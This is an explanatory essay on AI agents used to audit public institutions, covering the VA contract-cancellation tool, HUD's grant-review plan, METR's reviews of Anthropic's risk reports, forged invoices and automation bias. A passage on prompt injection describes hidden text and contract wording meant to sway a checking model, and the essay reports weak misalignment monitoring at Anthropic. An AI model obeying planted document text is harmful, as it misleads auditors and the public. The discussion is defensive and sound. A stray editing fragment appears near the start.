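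Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), its internal watchdog, uses a general chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, to review interview transcripts, questionnaires and other inspection data. One review that used the chatbot found that 64% of VA facilities did not track involuntary mental health holds at all, according to *The VA Tracks Involuntary Mental Health Holds on Spreadsheets* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a blog about federal agencies. Using the chatbot this way is fairly safe because inspectors can compare its summaries with the transcripts and recount the questionnaires themselves.

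text's source material, and none remains in the draft.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) pays out about $77 billion a year in grants, but its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told a Senate committee in July 2026 that the department does not know how recipients spend the money. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that Dennis wants AI to collect the details of every cheque a grantee writes to a vendor, along with the invoice or contract behind it, to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse. HUD planned to launch the tool on September 30, after a pilot with 10 grantees.

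Housing and technology experts told FedScoop that the tool could make grant reviews more efficient. But they feared it could make grant payments less predictable, burden small grantees that can't afford to contest its errors, and make politically motivated decisions easier. FedScoop contacted dozens of housing organisations and think tanks a week before the planned launch, and none had heard of it. HUD's public inventory of AI systems did not list the tool, although a source at the department said an update was under way.

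Dennis called the pilot a "great success". Collecting invoices from 10 grantees is a useful test of the technology, but it can't establish how often the tool would wrongly question a payment. To measure that error rate, HUD would need people to check a random sample of payments, including ones the tool did not question.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

An earlier project at the VA shows what can go wrong. In June 2025 the US nonprofit newsroom ProPublica examined an AI tool built to find contracts the department could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE with no experience in government or health care, had finished the first version on his second day. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000.

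The tool used a language model first to extract each contract's number, total value and other details, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. In both steps the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words. In a separate analysis of the code, ProPublica noted that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

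The model gave about 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes read an outdated version of the contract and sometimes took an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were available in public databases such as USASpending.

These errors should have been easy to notice. Together, the 1,100 contracts would have been worth about $37 billion, and a program that counted repeated values would have flagged the long run of identical amounts.

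The second step required a judgment that the documents could not support. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts for "direct patient care" but did not explain how the VA works or which services the law requires. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patients. Another contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model had filled in every field for that contract as "not found", but still assumed the work was administrative and marked the contract as "munchable". An agent should abstain when it has no information about a contract.

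The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. Officials made the final decisions and may have had other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations or that every one was a mistake.

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each contract several times before any cancellation. He also said the VA would not end contracts for services to veterans without a contingency plan. Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." But he said that VA staff later corrected the contract values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human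 review.

A current model would misread fewer contracts, but several of the faults were in the design. Any model would have missed details after the first 10,000 characters, and a better model does not help if nobody has defined what it should look for.

### Complete records

An agent can only check a claim against the records it has, and an institution may not have a complete set. The VA said in 2025 that it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs had counted 655. The lists the VA had disclosed were missing dozens of contracts and contained significant errors. An agent that relied on one of those lists could have reported that a cancelled contract was still running.

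*The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* lists fragmented data systems as one of the main obstacles to wider use of AI by audit offices. Before an office accepts that a dataset is complete, it can compare the number of records and their total value with a separate source, such as payments from the audited institution's bank account.

Some of the necessary records may be private. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks from its own AI. Anthropic claimed in the report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using a fuller internal version of the report.

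The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agent with only the public version might have reached the same verdict on the overall risk, but it would probably have overestimated how good the monitoring was.

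The review relied only on Anthropic's own internal report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could not check the report against the logs and test results behind it. For a later review, Anthropic also gave METR extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

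Anthropic publicly claimed that AI was significantly speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two. The claim was accurate but left out an important detail, which was how close the company's estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in Anthropic's internal report was just below two. The internal report described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also called a speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

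Private access can leave readers unable to check the reviewer's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An auditor who uses confidential records can publish a similar table and state which parts of the verdict depend on those records.

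Access helps only if there is a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. A reviewer can read every internal document and still be unable to judge whether a risk is "low" if the company never said what level would count as high.

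### Forged records and planted text

An agent also needs to check whether its records are genuine. In August 2026 an appeals board found that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). A legal expert told Robles that the US government was "fully unprepared" for how bad such fraud would get. A single suspected case doesn't show how common these forgeries are, but AI has made convincing invoices and bank statements easy to produce.

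Suppose a HUD grantee pays a friend's company $9,400 for repairs that never took place and submits a forged invoice for the same amount. An agent that compares the payment with the invoice will find that they match. Reading the invoice more carefully, checking its arithmetic or verifying the file's hash would not help, because the invoice was already false when the agent saved it.

The most useful check is getting evidence from an independent source, which the PCAOB's standard ranks above a company's own. For the repairs, the auditor could ask the building's tenants whether anyone did the work, or look up the vendor in a company registry. An office can't do this for every payment, but it could check a random sample along with the largest and most unusual ones. The agent can choose and prepare these cases, but it should describe a match with an unconfirmed invoice as "consistent with the grantee's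 documents", not as proof that the repairs were done.

A genuine document can contain text that someone added to influence an AI reader, which researchers call *prompt injection*. The text may be too small or faint for a person to notice. Language models receive instructions and documents in the same form, so an agent may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

Institutions and contractors have a motive to word their records to influence the model that checks them. After Lavingia published his code, VA contractors wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. Their questions were legitimate, but a less honest contractor could have used the code to write its next contract to get a favorable result from the model. A planted sentence can also mislead a model without giving it an order. In tests by Kumar and Chopra, attributing a wrong answer to a "verified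 source" was enough to make most models abandon a right one.

No single defence is reliable, so an office should limit the damage a planted sentence could do. The agent that reads outside documents should not be able to publish, send messages or alter records. Software can compare the text in a file with the text visible in an image of the page and report any difference to a person. The office can also plant harmless test sentences in some documents and measure how often the agent's verdict changes, as in the paired test for press articles.

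### Human review that catches errors

Almost every public body that uses AI says people make the final decision. This protects the institution under review only if those people sometimes reject what the AI proposes. Reviewers who see hundreds of plausible flags may start to approve them by habit, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

How well a team reviews an agent's flags can have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 claims and flags 140, of which 45 are false and 95 are correct. Suppose also that two teams each review all the flags. Each team mistakenly drops about 5% of the justified flags, but they differ in how many wrong flags they reject.

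| | Careful team | Hurried team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong flags remaining | 19 | 76 |
| Justified flags remaining | 43 | 43 |
| Precision after review | 69% | 36% |

Both offices could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every flag. Precision would have been 32% without any review, so the hurried team's review barely improved it.

An office can test whether its reviewers catch wrong flags by mixing some that it knows are wrong into their normal work. If the reviewers approve 12 of 20 such flags, the office has a serious problem, even though the sample is too small to give an exact rate. The office must remove these test cases before it acts on the review results.

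The office should also have people check a random sample of claims that the agent did not flag, since reviewers who see only flagged claims cannot find the errors it missed. The OECD reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses random audits to avoid automation bias in a system that checks benefit claims for inconsistencies.

Reviewers need time and information as well as formal authority. Some VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decision to cancel a contract. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE sometimes gave staff only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, about 40 words. If the later reviews worked the same way, staff would have struggled to explain why a hospital needs a contract that sounds administrative.

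To reduce anchoring, the reviewer could write down a provisional verdict before seeing the agent's. This takes longer than approving a finished report, so an office may have to give the agent fewer claims to check.

### A right of reply

Before publishing an accusation, an auditor or journalist should send it to the institution concerned and allow reasonable time for an answer. The institution may know about a later amendment, a missing file or an unusual definition that no search would have found.

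GAO's audit of the DOGE savings list shows the value of asking officials. State Department officials told the auditors that the procurement database was missing updates. An agent working only from that database could not have known this.

The message to the institution should include the claim as the agent read it, the records, the calculation and the proposed verdict. An agent can draft the message from the audit record. The institution's reply then needs checking like any other official claim, because agents tend to defer to institutions. If a finance director replies that payments rose after a late correction, the auditor should ask for the corrected ledger.

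A right to block publication differs from a right of reply because an institution that can veto a report can prevent readers from learning that an unfavourable one existed. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR reports that it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and did not alter its conclusions. The review may therefore have lost nothing, but readers have to take METR's word for that.

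Agents can produce accusations faster than the people accused can answer them. A town with a finance staff of two cannot respond to 50 queries in a week. An office using agents should send only as many queries as the recipient can reasonably answer, starting with the accusations that would matter most if true.

### Independence from the body under review

An agent's independence depends on who decides which records it receives, how it interprets ambiguous words, and whether its results are published. If a mayor's office makes those choices when its own claims are being checked, even an accurate agent can produce a misleading audit.

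Public distrust makes independent checking more important. An OECD publication on the independence of national audit institutions cites a 2024 survey in which 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government. People who distrust a government are unlikely to accept a check that it runs on itself.

*Trump's IG pick at the VA is 'watering down' oversight* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that some employees of the VA inspector general and former watchdogs have questioned the direction of the office, which is also short of staff. These are allegations, and they don't concern the chatbot. But a chatbot could make such a problem harder to see, because an office that wanted milder reports could instruct it to write them, and readers would notice only if the office published those instructions.

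Outside reviewers can also depend on the institution they review. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from a legally required audit.

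METR's published findings are evidence that Anthropic does not control it. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence on misalignment, disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold, and disclosed the redactions, all of which a reviewer under the company's control would have been less likely to do. The objection about authority remains, however, because METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see the records.

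Independence and access often conflict, since the people who can see the most of an institution's records tend to be those it has chosen to let in. A law that entitles an auditor to the records reduces the conflict. Without one, the auditor should publish the terms of access, including who paid, who could redact the report and who could end the arrangement.

An audit office may also depend on the company that makes its agent. This is another reason to repeat checks with a different company's model, particularly if the claims concern the agent's maker or one of its competitors.

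### An even-handed choice of targets

Suppose 5% of the claims from each of two political parties are false. A checker examines 400 claims from the first party and 40 from the second, and gets every verdict right. It finds 20 false claims from the first party and two from the second, so a journalist could accurately report that it caught the first party ten times as often. Improving the agent would not correct the impression that the first party is less truthful, because the bias comes from the choice of claims.

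To avoid bias in which claims it checks, an office can publish its selection rule before it sees any results. For example, it could check every statistical claim in all ministries' press releases for a month, or a random sample of those claims. It can still investigate tips and suspicious cases, but it should report those results separately. Tools that rank cases by risk also need a random sample, because they usually learn from past cases and may keep selecting the kinds of institution that auditors have examined before.

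HUD's plan to collect every payment has the advantage of not singling out particular grantees at the start. The critics' worry about politics applies more to what happens next. If officials can choose which flags to pursue, they can investigate only their opponents, even when the set of flags is complete. Publishing the number of flags and investigations by type of grantee and region would make such a pattern easier to detect.

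The agent's instructions can also favour one outcome. ProPublica found that the VA tool's prompt included clarifications only for past errors in which the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one passage probably came from a session in which a DOGE colleague found the tool not aggressive enough. If developers correct only misses, the false alarm rate will tend to rise even if nobody intends it to. Developers should therefore test each change on claims the agent wrongly flagged as well as claims it missed, and log the changes.

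The public can check these things only if it knows that an agent was involved. The VA had not disclosed AI's role in choosing which contracts to cut, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Reporters found the errors after they got access to the code. But publishing instructions makes them easier to game, as the contractors' messages suggest. An office could reasonably keep some thresholds secret while publishing its definitions, selection rule and error rates.

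### Wider scrutiny and its costs

The main argument for using agents is that people can check only a small share of what institutions say. The UK's statistics regulator counted 209 statistical statements in one week of government press releases. If each took a person three hours to check, the work would occupy about 17 full-time staff. An agent could check all of them for about $42 at Thucy's cost of 20 cents per messy claim. The real cost would be higher, since Thucy already had the right database and the $42 excludes human review. But even at a hundred times that cost, an agent could check far more claims than most newsrooms and audit offices can today.

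Small towns and minor agencies could benefit most, because reporters and auditors rarely examine them. A resident could use an agent to compare the town's road budget with its accounts, then bring a well-documented question to the next council meeting.

The same low cost makes it easy to produce false accusations in bulk. At 209 statements a week, a year's press releases would contain almost 11,000. If 95% of those were correct and the agent's false alarm rate was 5%, it would wrongly flag about 500 correct statements. Someone trying to discredit the government could publish all the flags without review, each with a convincing-looking citation.

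Answering a flag would burden a small grantee more than a large ministry. The ministry has lawyers and accountants who can explain a discrepancy, while the grantee may have to take someone away from its main work. HUD has tried to address part of this concern by letting grantees submit data daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. That makes reporting easier, but it doesn't help a grantee that has to prove a flag is wrong. A fairer rule would continue payments until a person has confirmed the problem, unless there is strong evidence of fraud.

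Heavy scrutiny could also lead institutions to publish less. An official who expects an automated challenge to every figure may replace "we filled 300 potholes" with "we made great progress on potholes", which nobody can check. Auditors can reduce this incentive by reporting the claims they confirm as well as those they contradict, and by noting when an institution stops publishing a figure.

These harms are a good reason to limit what people do with an agent's flags, but a weaker reason to forbid the checking. A wrong flag that an auditor resolves in private wastes a few hours, while one that appears in a headline or stops a grant does far more harm.

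### What an office can delegate

The evidence supports giving agents several parts of the work now, as long as an office checks each part for the errors agents typically make in it.

| Task | Evidence so far | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Find documents and leads in a large collection | An agent's reports contributed to at least 20 stories at The New York Times | A person reads the cited pages and a random sample of those the agent did not return |
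| Count or add up records in a database | The best models in ClaimDB judged at least 80% of the claims correctly | A reviewer reads the query and looks for missing values |
| Check sums in company filings | AuditFlow's fixed programs gave the right answer for 87% of known violations | The software lists every sum it could not check |
| Trace figures to their sources | When a strict program and a language model both accepted a figure, they were right 51 times out of 52 | A person traces the other figures, and every figure behind an accusation |
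| Summarise inspection material | The VA inspector general uses a chatbot for this, but its error rate is unknown | An inspector compares each finding with the transcripts |

The first and last rows are evidence that professionals find agents useful, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. The other three rows come from tests in which the agent or program already had the right data, so they provide little evidence of how well it can find that data.

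The evidence does not support letting an agent publish an accusation, cancel a contract or withhold money on its own. A person should also decide which reading of an ambiguous claim is fair and whether a suspicious document is genuine. An office should not ask an agent whether a service is essential, as DOGE did, unless someone who knows the service has defined "essential" and will review each answer.

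An office that wants to delegate more can first run the agent alongside its auditors for several months without acting on its verdicts. It can then compare the results claim by claim and have a third person settle the differences, since some will be the auditors' mistakes. If the agent rarely misses false claims of one routine type, such as quotations from the adopted budget in press releases, the office could accept its "supported" verdicts on that type and keep auditing a random sample of them. A person would still review every "contradicted" verdict, and the office would repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the source of the records.
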